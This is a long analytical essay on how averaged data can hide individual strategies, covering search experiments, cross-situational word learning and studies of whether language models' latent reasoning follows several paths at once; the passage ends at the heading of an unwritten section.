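Fific calls a strategy a "ghost" when researchers infer it from averaged data although nobody in the sample used it. His example is a group of only parallel and coactive searchers. If half have a contrast of −40 ms and the other half +40 ms, the average is zero and the group appears to search sequentially.

Fific suggests that equal numbers of people with each strategy would average out to a sequential result, but this also requires contrasts of similar size. In his data, the coactive contrasts reached +176 ms, while no parallel contrast was below −43 ms, so a group with equal numbers of both would probably still have looked coactive.

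The pooled result also depends on how many trials each experiment supplies. When Fific pooled all three experiments, the contrast was +20 ms, which would classify everyone as coactive. The visual experiments averaged about +68 ms together. The memory experiment averaged −15 ms and supplied 59% of the trials. If it had supplied about 82%, the pooled contrast would have been zero and all 26 data sets would have looked sequential, even though nobody had searched differently. Few researchers would pool such different tasks, but the same cancellation can happen among people doing one task.

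### A straight line through three averages

In the reduced design, all 26 data sets did look sequential after averaging, but for a different reason. Researchers who use this design count how many of the two items are unlike the target (zero for LL, one for LH or HL, two for HH), plot average response time against that count, and take a straight line as a sign of sequential search. The lines through Fific's averages had an *R*² (the share of variation a line accounts for) of 0.97 to 1.00.

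Merging LH and HL does not remove the evidence about strategy. The bend in the three points is RT(LL) minus twice the average of RT(LH) and RT(HL), plus RT(HH), which is exactly the mean interaction contrast. The problem is that *R*² hardly responds to it. If *D* is the difference between RT(LL) and RT(HH), a line through three equally spaced points has

*R*² = 1 / (1 + MIC²/(3*D*²)).

For the memory averages, the contrast is −15 ms and *D* is 105 ms, so *R*² is 0.99. *R*² would fall to 0.90 only if the contrast reached about 61 ms in either direction, four times its actual size. Parallel and coactive searchers can therefore produce a nearly perfect line.

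This mistake can happen without averaging over people. The lines for single data sets had an *R*² of at least 0.92, and on that basis Fific would have called every one of them sequential. When he instead tested for a bend using all the individual response times, the result agreed with the full design in 25 of the 26 cases (third row of the first table).

The exception was a data set whose HL trials averaged 623 ms and whose LL trials averaged 619 ms, although LL trials should be slower. The full design showed this violation, so Fific left the data set unclassified. The reduced design averaged the HL trials with the faster LH trials, which gave 593 ms and hid the violation, so the data set counted as sequential.

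Fific also reports the test for a bend on the data averaged over people. As with the full design, it indicated coactive processing in both visual experiments and parallel processing in the memory experiment. The count of 26 sequential data sets is therefore better evidence about *R*² than about the effects of averaging over people or merging conditions. The change in half of the classifications under the full design is better evidence that averaging over people can mislead.

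### When the test finds no interaction

Even that comparison assumes that the individual data sets were classified correctly, and 12 of them were "sequential" only because Fific detected no interaction. A contrast can fail to reach significance because it is zero or because the data are too noisy. In the experiment with patterns, one person had a contrast of +49 ms and counted as sequential, while another had +22 ms and counted as coactive. Fific's test statistics imply a standard error of about 34 ms for the first person and 10 ms for the second, so the first person's true contrast could easily have been the larger one.

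The memory data have the same weakness, with standard errors mostly between 10 and 14 ms. If a person's true contrast were −15 ms, a test on a data set with errors that large would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Five of the six memory data sets that counted as sequential are statistically compatible with a true contrast of −15 ms. In the exponential example above, a parallel searcher had a contrast of only −17 ms, even though LL trials took 150 ms longer than HH trials. In the memory experiment, that difference was only 105 ms. Townsend had already warned in 1990 that some studies reporting no interaction might have lacked statistical power.

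If all ten memory data sets had a true contrast of −15 ms, we would expect two or three to look parallel and the rest sequential. Fific's counts of four and six are not very different from that, so they are weak evidence that people used different strategies.

The contrasts are more informative than the counts. If they all had the same true value, their squared deviations from the average, each divided by its squared standard error, should add up to about nine. They add up to about 28, and a total that large would occur by chance roughly once in a thousand times if the trials were independent. Low power therefore cannot explain all the variation, and the true contrasts must have differed between people, between delays, or both.

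The contrasts could all have had the same sign, however. Even if all five people searched in parallel, their contrasts could differ in size because similar-sounding words slowed some people more than others, or because some people's comparison times varied more. Person 3's large negative contrasts at both delays are good evidence of parallel search, given the method's assumptions. The evidence that anyone in the memory experiment searched sequentially is weaker.

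There may also be more than three possibilities. Smith and Little discuss Sternberg's additive-factors method, an ancestor of this design that also looks for interactions. They think that if the interaction differed significantly between people, researchers would probably consider other models. In some of these, a stage begins before the previous one has finished, while others combine sequential and parallel stages in one network.

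### Individual tests with fewer trials

In a later experiment with many more participants, reported in *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups*, Johansson and Ulrich (2024) showed 55 people grids of 16 squares online and asked whether the squares formed rows or columns. The squares' spacing, brightness or both could indicate the answer. When both cues were present, they always agreed, so a person could answer after processing only one. Under these conditions, a sequential searcher should still have a contrast of zero, but a parallel searcher who answers as soon as either process finishes should have a positive contrast.

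Johansson and Ulrich also used the survivor interaction contrast. It applies the same formula at each moment after the display appears, but to the share of responses still to come instead of the average response time. In an exhaustive search, this curve goes both below and above zero if the search is sequential, but only below zero if it is parallel. Researchers can then support sequential search with a distinctive pattern instead of the absence of an interaction. Fific's counts, however, used only averages. The curve helps less when people can stop after one cue, because sequential search then predicts a curve that stays at zero.

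Most of the 55 people in the experiment showed neither an interaction in their averages nor a reliable departure from zero in their curves, and Johansson and Ulrich concluded that these people processed the two cues sequentially. Seven people had a non-zero mean interaction contrast. Some or all of them may also have searched sequentially, because Houpt and Townsend had found that the two tests together misclassify about 10% of sequential searchers of this kind, so five or six errors would be expected among 55 people.

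The patterns the exceptions showed are harder to explain as error. Misclassification should make about 5% of participants look like exhaustive parallel searchers and about 5% look like parallel searchers who stop early. But six people, or 10.9%, showed the pattern for parallel search that stops early. If the true rate were 5%, six or more would turn up in about 6% of such experiments. Johansson and Ulrich therefore leave open whether these people really differed, and call for longer studies of single participants.

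The reported trial numbers for the visual search experiment imply about 36 trials per person in each relevant condition, compared with several hundred in the memory experiment. Failing to detect an interaction in one person is therefore weak evidence that there was none. In the group averages, a statistical model with an interaction did somewhat better than one without. A few people searching in parallel could have produced that result, but so could an interaction in everyone that was too small to detect in individuals.

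A hierarchical model can make better use of such data by estimating each person's value and the spread of values across people at the same time, so that noisy individual estimates draw on data from the rest of the group. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to distinguishing serial and parallel processing* (Houpt and Fifić, 2017) develops such a model for the mean interaction contrast. *Bayesian analyses of cognitive architecture* (Houpt, Heathcote and Eidels, 2017) applies Bayesian methods to the survivor interaction contrast. Bayesian methods can also compare the evidence for a zero and a non-zero contrast, whereas an ordinary significance test cannot provide evidence that the contrast is zero.

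A hierarchical model can still produce an average that describes nobody if it assumes that everyone's contrast comes from a single bell-shaped distribution. For a group made up of parallel and coactive searchers, such a model could put the centre of the distribution near zero, even though no one's contrast is near zero. Johansson and Ulrich report that Smith and Little advise researchers who test the contrast to check whether people's values form one cluster or two.

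## Word learning: one guess or many tracked meanings

Someone who hears an unfamiliar word can usually see several things it could mean, and often only later uses of the word show which is right. The learner must therefore remember something from one use to the next, and psychologists disagree about whether it is a set of candidate meanings or a single guess. Much of the early evidence came from average scores, which both theories can explain.

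Researchers study this problem in the laboratory through cross-situational word learning. In Yu and Smith's 2007 experiment, adults saw pictures of two to four objects at a time and heard an invented word for each, but could not tell which word went with which object. Each word always came with its own object, while the other objects varied from trial to trial. Nobody told the participants whether they were right. At the end they heard each word again and chose its object from four, and as a group they did far better than chance.

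Yu and Smith concluded that learners must consider several meanings for a word at once. A learner could do this by strengthening the link between a word and every object in view each time the word occurs. The right object is always in view, so its link ends up the strongest. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023) adds that, on this account, at least some of the learning happens without awareness.

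In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) proposed that learners remember much less. A learner guesses one meaning and forgets the alternatives. If the guessed object is there when the word next occurs, the learner keeps the guess, and otherwise picks a new one from whatever is in view. In *Propose but verify*, Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) gave this strategy its name and tested it with pictures.

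### A smooth curve from sudden guesses

Suppose each trial shows five objects, and a learner never forgets a right guess and replaces a wrong one at random. Suppose too that no wrong object appears twice with the same word, so the next trial always reveals a wrong guess. The learner is still wrong after *n* trials only if all *n* random guesses missed the right meaning, which has probability 0.8ⁿ. Expected accuracy is therefore 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 20%, 36%, 49%, 59% and 67% over the first five trials.

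This curve rises smoothly and gradually flattens, but each learner goes from knowing nothing about the word to knowing it in a single trial. A third of them still haven't learned it after five trials. As with Smith and Ell's simulated learners, the average shows how many have learned the word.

A gradual learner can produce the same curve. Suppose this learner closes a fifth of the gap between current accuracy and 100% on every trial, regardless of the previous choice. Accuracy starts at 20%, rises by a fifth of 80 points to 36%, then by a fifth of 64 points to about 49%. The two curves also match on every later trial, so averaging more data would not help distinguish these learners.

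Yu and Smith also found that people learned less when each trial showed more objects. Learners who kept only one guess per word would show the same pattern. By the same reasoning, after five trials they would average 97% accuracy with two objects, 87% with three and 76% with four.

### Sudden learning in single animals

The obvious remedy seems to be looking at individual curves, which Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam did systematically in 2004 for animals in conditioning experiments. They reported that an individual's responding usually rose abruptly, often going from its untrained level to its final level within one to ten trials. The average rose gradually because the animals' responding increased at different times and to different levels. Estes and others had warned of this effect decades earlier, but few researchers had checked individual curves.

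Harris followed their suggestion and fitted a curve to the trial-by-trial response rates of individual rats learning to approach a food tray at a signal. The rats often started responding late, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually. A smooth exponential curve with a threshold fitted each rat's data equally well. If that curve is right, learning begins on the first trial but does not affect behaviour until it is strong enough.

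A person learning words could likewise strengthen several links gradually and always choose the object with the strongest one. Their answers would switch from wrong to right on a single trial, even though the links had been changing all along. A sudden jump in one person's answers therefore does not prove that the person held only one guess. A better test is whether the person remembers the objects they did not choose.

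### The trial after a mistake

Suppose "zud" means bear, and a participant sees a bear, a door and three other objects and chooses the door. The next time "zud" occurs, the participant sees a bear and four new objects. A participant who remembered only the guess "door" has to choose at random and will be right 20% of the time, while one who also linked the word to the bear should do better. The table shows this test applied to the two learners with identical averages.

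| Trial | Average accuracy, both learners | Accuracy after an error, one guess | Accuracy after an error, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 20% | 59% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% | 67% |

Medina and colleagues first used this test with 40-second videos of parents talking to their infants. They muted the sound and played an invented word at the moment the parent said the target word. In a preliminary experiment, only 7% of the scenes were clear enough for at least half of the viewers to identify the word. In the main experiment, people watched five scenes for each of 12 words, mixed in with scenes for the other words, and guessed after every scene. After a wrong guess, they were right 11% of the time on the next scene for that word. People who saw the same videos without any earlier scenes were right 9% of the time.

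The order of the scenes also mattered. One group saw an informative scene first and then four uninformative ones. Its accuracy was 66% on the first scene and 41% on the fifth. Groups that saw the informative scene third or fifth were less accurate than this on the fifth scene, even the group for which that scene was the informative one. Someone who keeps a full tally of possible meanings should reach the same result whatever the order. The first group's drop in accuracy also shows that people often abandoned or forgot correct guesses, so even the people who started best were not the perfect one-guess learners in the table.

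Trueswell and colleagues then tried simpler materials, in case real scenes had contained too much to remember. In their first experiment, 15 students heard 12 invented words five times each and clicked on one of five pictures each time. Average accuracy rose reliably but slowly, reaching 31% on the fourth trial. Students were right nearly half the time after a correct choice but only about 20% of the time after an error. Eye tracking gave the same result. After an error, students looked at the right picture no more than at a randomly chosen wrong one.

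A second experiment, with 29 students, made one of the five trials for each target word much easier by showing only two pictures. A student who chose wrongly on that trial had just one alternative to remember. On the next trial, which showed five pictures, accuracy after an error was still at chance.

In the third experiment, 63 students saw only two pictures on at least the first two trials for each target word, so chance was 50%. After a correct choice, accuracy rose from 78% on the second trial to about 93% on the fifth. After an error, it stayed near 50%, though slightly above chance on the second and fifth trials. This time people also looked more at the right picture than the wrong one after an error, so they remembered something about the object they had rejected. Trueswell and colleagues suspected that the small effect on choices was spurious because it did not appear on the third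 or fourth trial. But the second trial had the most data, so the effect there deserves some weight.

Asking people to choose on every trial might have pushed them into making a single guess. To check this, Trueswell and colleagues ran versions of the first two experiments in which 47 other people did not choose until the fourth trial. Their accuracy on that trial was between 32% and 43%, depending on the condition, and did not differ reliably from that of people who had chosen on every trial. This shows that choosing didn't change how much people learned, but it can't show whether they learned in the same way, because the after-error test requires earlier choices.

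### How much forgetting the test can tolerate

Trueswell and colleagues also simulated propose-but-verify with a learner who sometimes forgets. They estimated from the students' answers that students remembered a new guess 26% of the time and a guess they had already confirmed 71% of the time. With these values, and if wrong guesses never reappear, the expected averages are roughly 20%, 24%, 27%, 29% and 30%. These are much closer to the students' scores than the perfect learner's 67% is.

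The match shows that single guesses are enough to explain the slow rise, but a gradual model might match it too. The model is also slightly less simple than "one free parameter" suggests. Trueswell and colleagues used one value of that parameter before a guess was confirmed and another afterwards, and they estimated both again for the third experiment.

Poor memory also makes the after-error result less decisive. If people forget most of their own new guesses, they probably forget even more of the objects they didn't choose. If they remembered the rejected picture in the second experiment one time in ten and otherwise chose at random, their accuracy after an error would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. That experiment had 232 relevant pairs of trials, and about half began with an error, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. An accuracy of 28% would probably have been distinguishable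 from the 20% expected by chance, but 24%, the accuracy if they remembered one picture in twenty, could easily have gone unnoticed. The result therefore rules out a good memory for alternatives but not a weak one.

### Why errors collect on hard words

The after-error test also pools results, usually over words and people, which can distort its result. Suppose a gradual learner finds half the words easy and half hard. Accuracy on easy words rises from 60% on one trial to 80% on the next, while accuracy on hard words stays at 20%. For any given word, the previous choice doesn't affect the next one.

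On a test of 100 easy and 100 hard words, this learner makes 40 errors on the easy words and 80 on the hard ones, so hard words make up half of the test but two-thirds of the errors. On the next trial, the learner gets 80% of the easy words and 20% of the hard words right, whether or not the previous choice was correct. Pooled accuracy is therefore (40 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2)/120 = 40% after an error and (60 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2)/80 = 65% after a correct choice. A researcher might conclude that the learner was relying on the last guess, although the 25-point gap comes entirely from mixing the two kinds of word.

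Differences in difficulty between words can create such a gap, but they cannot easily bring accuracy after an error down to chance. The pooled figure is a weighted average, so it can't fall below the accuracy on the hardest words, and it approaches that level only if nearly all the errors come from those words. In the first experiment with pictures, average accuracy on the fourth trial was 31%. A gradual learner who reached that average by scoring 42% on half the words and 20% on the rest would still score about 29% after an error. To score 21%, the learner would have to know about one word in seven almost perfectly and nothing about the others, which would look much more like sudden learning than gradual learning.

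Trueswell and colleagues partly guarded against the problem by testing averages for each word as well as for each person. When every word counts equally, errors on hard words no longer get extra weight. In the example above, accuracy after an error would return to (80 + 20)/2 = 50%, the same as the learner's overall accuracy on that trial. People were at chance after errors in the first two experiments by both kinds of average. But neither average corrects for words that are hard for some people and easy for others, such as an invented word that reminds one participant of a bear.

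The videos are more vulnerable because the scenes differed so much in difficulty. Comparing 11% with 9% is fair only if each scene has the same weight in both averages. Medina and colleagues did examine a scene in which 65% of viewers had guessed correctly. The other 35% did no better on the next scene than people who had seen nothing before it, even though the earlier scene had made the answer fairly clear. But people who miss an easy answer may also be paying less attention, so looking only at those who made errors can over-represent inattentive people as well as hard words.

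### What learners keep besides the guess

Later experiments found some of the memory that the original tests had missed. Roembke and McMurray (2021), in *Multiple components of statistical word learning are resource dependent*, describe a study in which Dautriche and Chemla took account of whether a wrongly chosen object had reappeared. Someone who remembers a wrong guess and sees that object again will probably choose it again, which pulls accuracy below chance. Pooling these trials with the rest can hide a small benefit from remembering alternatives. When Dautriche and Chemla separated them, accuracy improved after errors. In Trueswell and colleagues' first experiment, however, pooling would have lowered accuracy after an error by only about one percentage point, because the same wrong object returned on the next trial only about a fifth of the time.

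Yurovsky, Fricker and colleagues looked for partial knowledge by training people in two blocks. The second block mixed new words with words that people had failed to learn in the first. People learned the old words faster than the new ones. This result is more convincing because words that people have already failed to learn are likely to be harder than average, so without any partial knowledge, people should have learned them more slowly.

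Eye movements gave more direct evidence. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* (Roembke and McMurray, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers with eight words. Each word always appeared with its right object, but a particular wrong object was also present on 60% of its trials. People looked at this competitor more than at an unrelated object, even on trials when they clicked on the right object, so they had stored more than the meaning they chose. A slightly modified version of propose-but-verify, in which learners partly remember earlier guesses, could also explain this result, because the competitor could have been one of those guesses.

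In the 2025 study, Roembke and McMurray examined how such links disappear. In two experiments, with 40 and 42 adults, they first paired each word with two objects and then taught people which of the two was correct. Weak links to the wrong object faded quickly. Stronger ones were still visible in people's eye movements after their accuracy had reached its ceiling, so people can score perfectly and still link a word to a second meaning. Because the experimenters had taught the second link, the result shows that people can hold two meanings, but not how often they do so when learning from ambiguous scenes.

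Roembke and McMurray tried to measure both kinds of learning in the same data. They estimated how accuracy depended on whether a person had been right the last time a word occurred, and separately on how often the person had met the word. Accuracy depended on both, and the effect of the last answer grew during training. They took this as support for a hybrid account, in which people gradually build up links between words and meanings and also test explicit guesses.

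However, a one-guess learner could produce part of this pattern. In the forgetful simulation, accuracy after a correct choice rises from 41% on the second trial to about 54% on the fifth, because a growing share of the right guesses have been confirmed. Accuracy after an error stays at 20%. Average accuracy and the effect of the last answer therefore both increase with exposure, even though the learner never tracks a second meaning. Improvement with exposure is good evidence of tracking several meanings only if it also appears after errors.

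The effect of the last answer is equally ambiguous. Pigeons show it in a similar task, and they are unlikely to be testing explicit hypotheses. In a model by McMurray and colleagues, a learner strengthens the word's links to all the objects in view, but strengthens the link to the chosen object more. Such a learner would tend to repeat correct choices and could score barely above chance after wrong ones, while still keeping weak links to the alternatives.

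In the 2021 study, Roembke and McMurray used a dual task to test which parts of the learning require effort. While learning the words, some people had to remember several numbers and others only one. If the extra load had disrupted only the effect of the last answer, that would have suggested a deliberate guessing system alongside an automatic tally. Roembke and McMurray concluded instead that more than one component of the learning depends on limited mental resources. A single system relying on general memory and attention would also produce this result.

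In their 2023 review, Roembke and colleagues favoured a mixed account. They suggest that the balance between gradual learning and guessing may depend on how ambiguous each trial is, how easily people can name the objects, and what instructions they receive. Yurovsky and Frank (2014), in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*, had already tried to reconcile the theory of parallel statistical learning with experiments showing that people learn much less from statistics than the theory implies. A mixed account fits the evidence best, but results from trials after an error limit how strong the extra links can be, because in most of the original experiments those links had no detectable effect on what people chose next.

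Some modellers have tried to infer the mixture from average scores alone. Tilles and Fontanari (2013), in *Reinforcement and inference in cross-situational word learning*, modelled a learner who spreads confidence over several objects. One parameter controls how much confidence moves to the objects present when a word occurs, and another controls inferences such as assuming that a new word names a new object. They adjusted both to match average accuracy in published experiments, and concluded that people's strategies varied widely with the experimental conditions. But the model treats a learner's confidence in the right object as the expected accuracy, and the same average accuracy could occur if everyone was partly confident or if some people were certain of the right object and the rest were wrong.

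Different learners may also use different methods. Wang, Luo and Li found in *Four‐ and six‐year‐old children track a single meaning* that four- and six-year-olds kept only one meaning for a word when it was clear which object the word referred to. Other researchers have suggested that gradual learning is more common in young children than in adults. Some people may not manage the task at all. Roembke and colleagues describe an experiment on people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, in which the group scored above chance overall, although seven of the 16 participants scored at chance.

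## Latent reasoning: one path or several at once

Psychologists have to use choices and eye movements to infer what a word learner remembers. Researchers studying an open language model can read its internal state at every step and change it to see what happens. Some have used this access to ask whether a model can follow several lines of reasoning at once.

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. The model's next input is that token's vector, the list of numbers that represents it. This vector contains nothing about the tokens that weren't picked. In latent reasoning, the model passes intermediate results along as vectors without turning them into words. It never has to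 pick a token, so a single vector might hold several candidate paths at once, which researchers call superposition.

### A weighted blend of tokens

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed a version that needs no training. If a model gives "multiply" a probability of 60% and "add" 40%, its next input is 0.6 times the vector for "multiply" plus 0.4 times the vector for "add". In general, the next input is

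*p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + …,

where *p*₁ is the probability of token 1 and *e*₁ is its vector. In practice Zhang and colleagues blend only the 10 or 15 likeliest tokens. When the reasoning ends, the model writes its answer in ordinary words.

Their argument for parallel search starts from the probability that an ordinary model gives answer *y* to question *x*. This is an average over every token *t* that the model might have picked along the way:

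*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*t* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*).

Soft Thinking averages the tokens first and runs the model once on the result, rather than running the model on each token and averaging the outputs. The two procedures give the same answer if the model's output depends linearly on its input. Zhang and colleagues assume this linearity as an approximation at every step, so one pass stands in for an enormous number of paths. But a language model is not linear, so the two procedures can give different results, as they do for Estes's exponential learning curves. Even if the approximation were exact, Soft Thinking would only reproduce the average answer of many ordinary runs that each followed one path, so the answers alone could not reveal a parallel search.

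The published evidence for Soft Thinking was mostly accuracy scores. With it, QwQ-32B averaged 86.3% on four tests of maths and science, compared with 83.8% for ordinary reasoning, and used 11.6% fewer tokens. About two-thirds of the accuracy gain came from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the improvement amounts to solving two more. Zhang and colleagues also reported the best of several settings for their stopping rule, which inflates a score just as reporting the best of several prompts does.

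They also traced the probabilities while the model multiplied 43 by 34. The probabilities were spread over several tokens when the model was choosing how to proceed, and almost all on one token when it was calculating. At one point the probability was split between multiplying by 4 and by 30, and the model went on with 4. But an ordinary model also computes such a spread at every step, before the software picks a token, so the split doesn't show that the model was working on both multiplications at once.

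The idea still appears in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), which describes the blended vectors as preserving the alternatives from the model's next-token distribution. The input does preserve them, but this doesn't show whether the model uses them.

### Feeding the hidden state back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, had already proposed a method, Coconut, that bypasses the vocabulary. It takes the last hidden state, the vector from which a model normally computes its token probabilities, and feeds it back as the next input. They call each such vector a continuous thought. A model has to learn to use these vectors, so they first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with a continuous thought, then the first two steps, and so on until no written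 steps were left.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. In a small example, the model would read that Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket, then decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The real puzzles have many more branches, most of which don't lead to the answer. Coconut answered 97.0% of the puzzles correctly, while the same model trained to write out its reasoning answered 77.5% correctly.

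To see what the continuous thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues interrupted the model and made it continue in words. One puzzle had four possible next categories. After one continuous thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which "lempus" doesn't lead to. They concluded that the model had kept several branches open, as in a breadth-first search, which examines every option at one depth before going deeper.

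The change of branch is evidence that the model does not commit to its favourite immediately. The spread after one thought is weaker evidence, because a model that had identified the four options but not yet evaluated any would give each 0.25, and 0.33 is not far above that.

Hao and colleagues also measured, across the whole test set, how much probability fell on the top one, two and three candidates. The probability was well spread after one thought and more concentrated after two. They calculated these figures separately for each puzzle and each thought, so pooling did not create the spread, but it is still unclear what the spread means.

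Their own comparisons suggest that the continuous thoughts contributed little to the score on ProsQA. A model that went through the same staged training without continuous thoughts reached 95.5%, and one that received meaningless pause tokens in their place reached 96.6%. Most of the gain over written reasoning must have come from the training schedule. The thoughts helped more on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy was 34.1% with them, 24.1% with pause tokens and 21.6% with neither. Written reasoning still did better, at 42.9%. So latent steps can improve accuracy, but a model that followed one path at a time could also benefit from them.

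### How averaging can create a second path

A researcher who wants to count paths needs a measure that works when the model favours some paths over others. The usual choice is based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the model's support for the paths is *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, adding up to one, the effective number of paths is

*N* = exp(−Σ *P* ln *P*).

A model that gives all its support to one path has *N* = 1, and one that divides its support equally between two has *N* = 2. A 90–10 split gives 1.38.

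Now suppose a model gives 90% of its support to path A and 10% to path B at one step, swaps them at the next, and keeps alternating. It mainly follows one path at every step, but each path's average support over the steps is 50%, so calculating *N* from those averages gives two.

| Model | Support for A and B at odd steps | Support at even steps | *N* at each step | *N* from averaged support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
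| Stays with A | 90–10 | 90–10 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Alternates | 90–10 | 10–90 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| Follows both | 50–50 | 50–50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Entropy obeys a rule much like the law of total covariance. The entropy of the averaged support equals the average per-step entropy plus a term that measures how much the support changes from step to step. That term is never negative, so averaging the support first never lowers the entropy. For the alternating model, the average per-step entropy is 0.33, the extra term is 0.37, and the total is 0.69, which is the natural logarithm of 2.

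Averaging across problems has the same effect. If a model uses only method A on half of the problems and only method B on the other half, its average support is 50–50, even though it never supported both methods on any single problem. The researcher therefore has to calculate *N* for each step of each problem before averaging.

### Counting paths in a chain of superposition

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of measure to argue that its models follow several paths at once. Like Soft Thinking, its method feeds blends of token vectors back into the model, but it trains the model to make each blend stand in for two or four tokens of a written solution. With two tokens per blend, a model with about a billion parameters averaged 55.8% on four sets of arithmetic problems. The same model trained on written reasoning averaged 53.8% and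 needed more than five times as many steps.

To count paths, Deng and colleagues first needed to know what the alternatives were. They had GPT-5 write other valid solutions to the GSM8k test problems, and then removed faulty solutions and near-duplicates by hand and by a similarity check. This left more than one solution for 1,310 of the 1,319 problems. They then calculated the effective number for each problem as follows:

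1. They lined up each solution with the latent steps, so that each step corresponds to two or four of the solution's tokens.
2. At each step, they added up the probability that the model gave to those tokens, ignoring any outside its 100 likeliest.
3. For each solution, they averaged the logarithm of this probability over all the steps.
4. They converted the averages back from logarithms and rescaled them to add up to one, which gave the support *P* for each solution.
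5. They calculated *N* from these values.

A model that follows a single path might still get some credit for other paths that begin the same way, so they counted only values above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning. They describe 1.7 as roughly a 70–30 split between two paths, but their own formula gives 1.84 for that split. A value of 1.7 corresponds to about 78–22, so the threshold is a little easier to pass than they suggest.

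Most problems passed it, and the average was between three and four paths. The second-ranked path typically had more than 60% as much support as the leading path.

Deng and colleagues calculated *N* separately for each problem, so a mixture of problems solved in different ways could not have produced these values. But they averaged over the steps (in step 3) before calculating *N*. The alternating model in the table would give each path's tokens a probability of 0.9 at half the steps and 0.1 at the other half, so both averages would be the same and the model would score exactly 2. Even a model that favoured path A on three-quarters of its steps and B on the rest would score 1.75, just above the threshold.

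Shared tokens could raise the score further. Different solutions to one problem often use the same numbers, and a token that appears in several solutions at the same step counts towards all of them. Suppose a problem has five solutions and the model follows only one. At half the steps, all five solutions have the same token, and the model gives it 0.9. At the other half, the model gives 0.9 to the token of the solution it is following and 0.01 to each of the others. It would score about 2.8. The real overlap may well be smaller, but the example shows that 1.7 isn't a safe threshold for every set of solutions. Deng and colleagues found more parallelism in models trained to pack more tokens into each step, but having more tokens per step also gives solutions more chances to overlap.

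They also found that each blend usually gave high probability to more than one token from the original written solution. The tokens in a blend can therefore be successive parts of one path rather than parts of several.

None of this shows that the models alternated or that the three or four paths are an artefact. Deng and colleagues give one step-by-step example, in which *N* is above 1.7 at every step. Alternation cannot explain that, though shared tokens might. But this problem has the highest *N* of all, so it is weak evidence about the typical problem. Calculating *N* at every step for all 1,310 problems would show how much of the average depends on changes between steps.

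### Replacing a blend with a single token

Measures like these are probes, which show what a researcher can read from a vector, but the model may not use that information. In an intervention, the researcher changes the vector and records what the model does differently. The comparison is between the same model on the same problem with and without the change, so differences between problems cancel out before averaging.

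In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested Soft Thinking in this way on nearly a million reasoning steps that QwQ-32B produced for two years of AIME problems. They fed the model the blend, then only its most likely token, then only its second most likely token, and compared the model's predictions for the next token. The prediction from the blend was usually almost identical to the one from the most likely token alone, and often had almost nothing in common with the one from the second most likely token. If the model had been following both paths at a step, removing the second token should have changed its prediction there, whatever it did at other steps.

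But many blends consist almost entirely of one token, so removing the rest could hardly make a difference. Wu and colleagues therefore picked steps where the two most likely tokens led in different directions, and set their weights to 60% and 40%. They then read the model's intermediate layers with the logit lens, a technique that converts a hidden state into token probabilities as if it came from the final layer. In the first two or three layers, the continuations of both tokens became more prominent. In later layers, the continuations of the most likely token dominated and those of the runner-up faded.

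This result is an average over many steps. Wu and colleagues measured the share of the most likely token's top continuations that also appeared for the blend, and this share rose to about 1. Since 1 is the maximum, the blend kept that token's continuations at nearly every step. The average for the runner-up fell but stayed above zero. Wu and colleagues attribute the remainder to continuations that both tokens share, but a minority of steps where the blend kept both paths would also produce it.

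Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, began with a weaker comparison. They measured the entropy of QwQ-32B's token probabilities at five layers, with Soft Thinking and with ordinary reasoning, and averaged it over steps and problems. The averages for the two methods were nearly identical. (The paper gives the number of problems as 500 in one place and five in another.) But the averages could also match if Soft Thinking made the model more uncertain at some steps and less uncertain at others. The two chains of reasoning also differed in content.

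They therefore replaced single blends with their most likely token, once every 50 steps, leaving earlier inputs unchanged. The hidden states barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This is also an average, but since the similarity can't exceed 1, at most about 4% of the measurements were below 0.9.

A few per cent of steps could still matter. QwQ-32B often writes about 4,000 tokens for a maths problem, so even 1% would be 40 steps, and those might be where the reasoning branches. The average blend also had an entropy of only 0.18, equivalent to 1.2 tokens, so most replacements changed very little. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also tested blends that gave 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight. In the middle layers, the hidden states still ended up close to those that the likeliest token produced alone. Together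 with Wu and colleagues' 60–40 test, this is good evidence that models without special training follow one path even when they receive a balanced blend.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary training causes this, because it rewards a model for settling on one next token. They fed equal blends to copies of Pythia-1B saved throughout its training. The final layer's entropy started near its maximum and fell gradually over training. It stayed high in a copy with random weights.

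Neither group reproduced the gain in accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' tests on eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking averaged between 2.3 and 6.4 percentage points below ordinary sampling, depending on the model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that it scored slightly below ordinary reasoning on both maths tests they repeated. Accuracy can't establish the model's strategy, but these results leave less of a gain for parallel search to explain. Wu and colleagues did get better scores by adding random noise to the blends. The noise makes separate attempts differ, but the better scores don't show that any single attempt follows several paths.

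Deng and colleagues accept the finding about untrained blends, but they claim that a model can learn to use superposition if trained for it.

### Removing the latent steps

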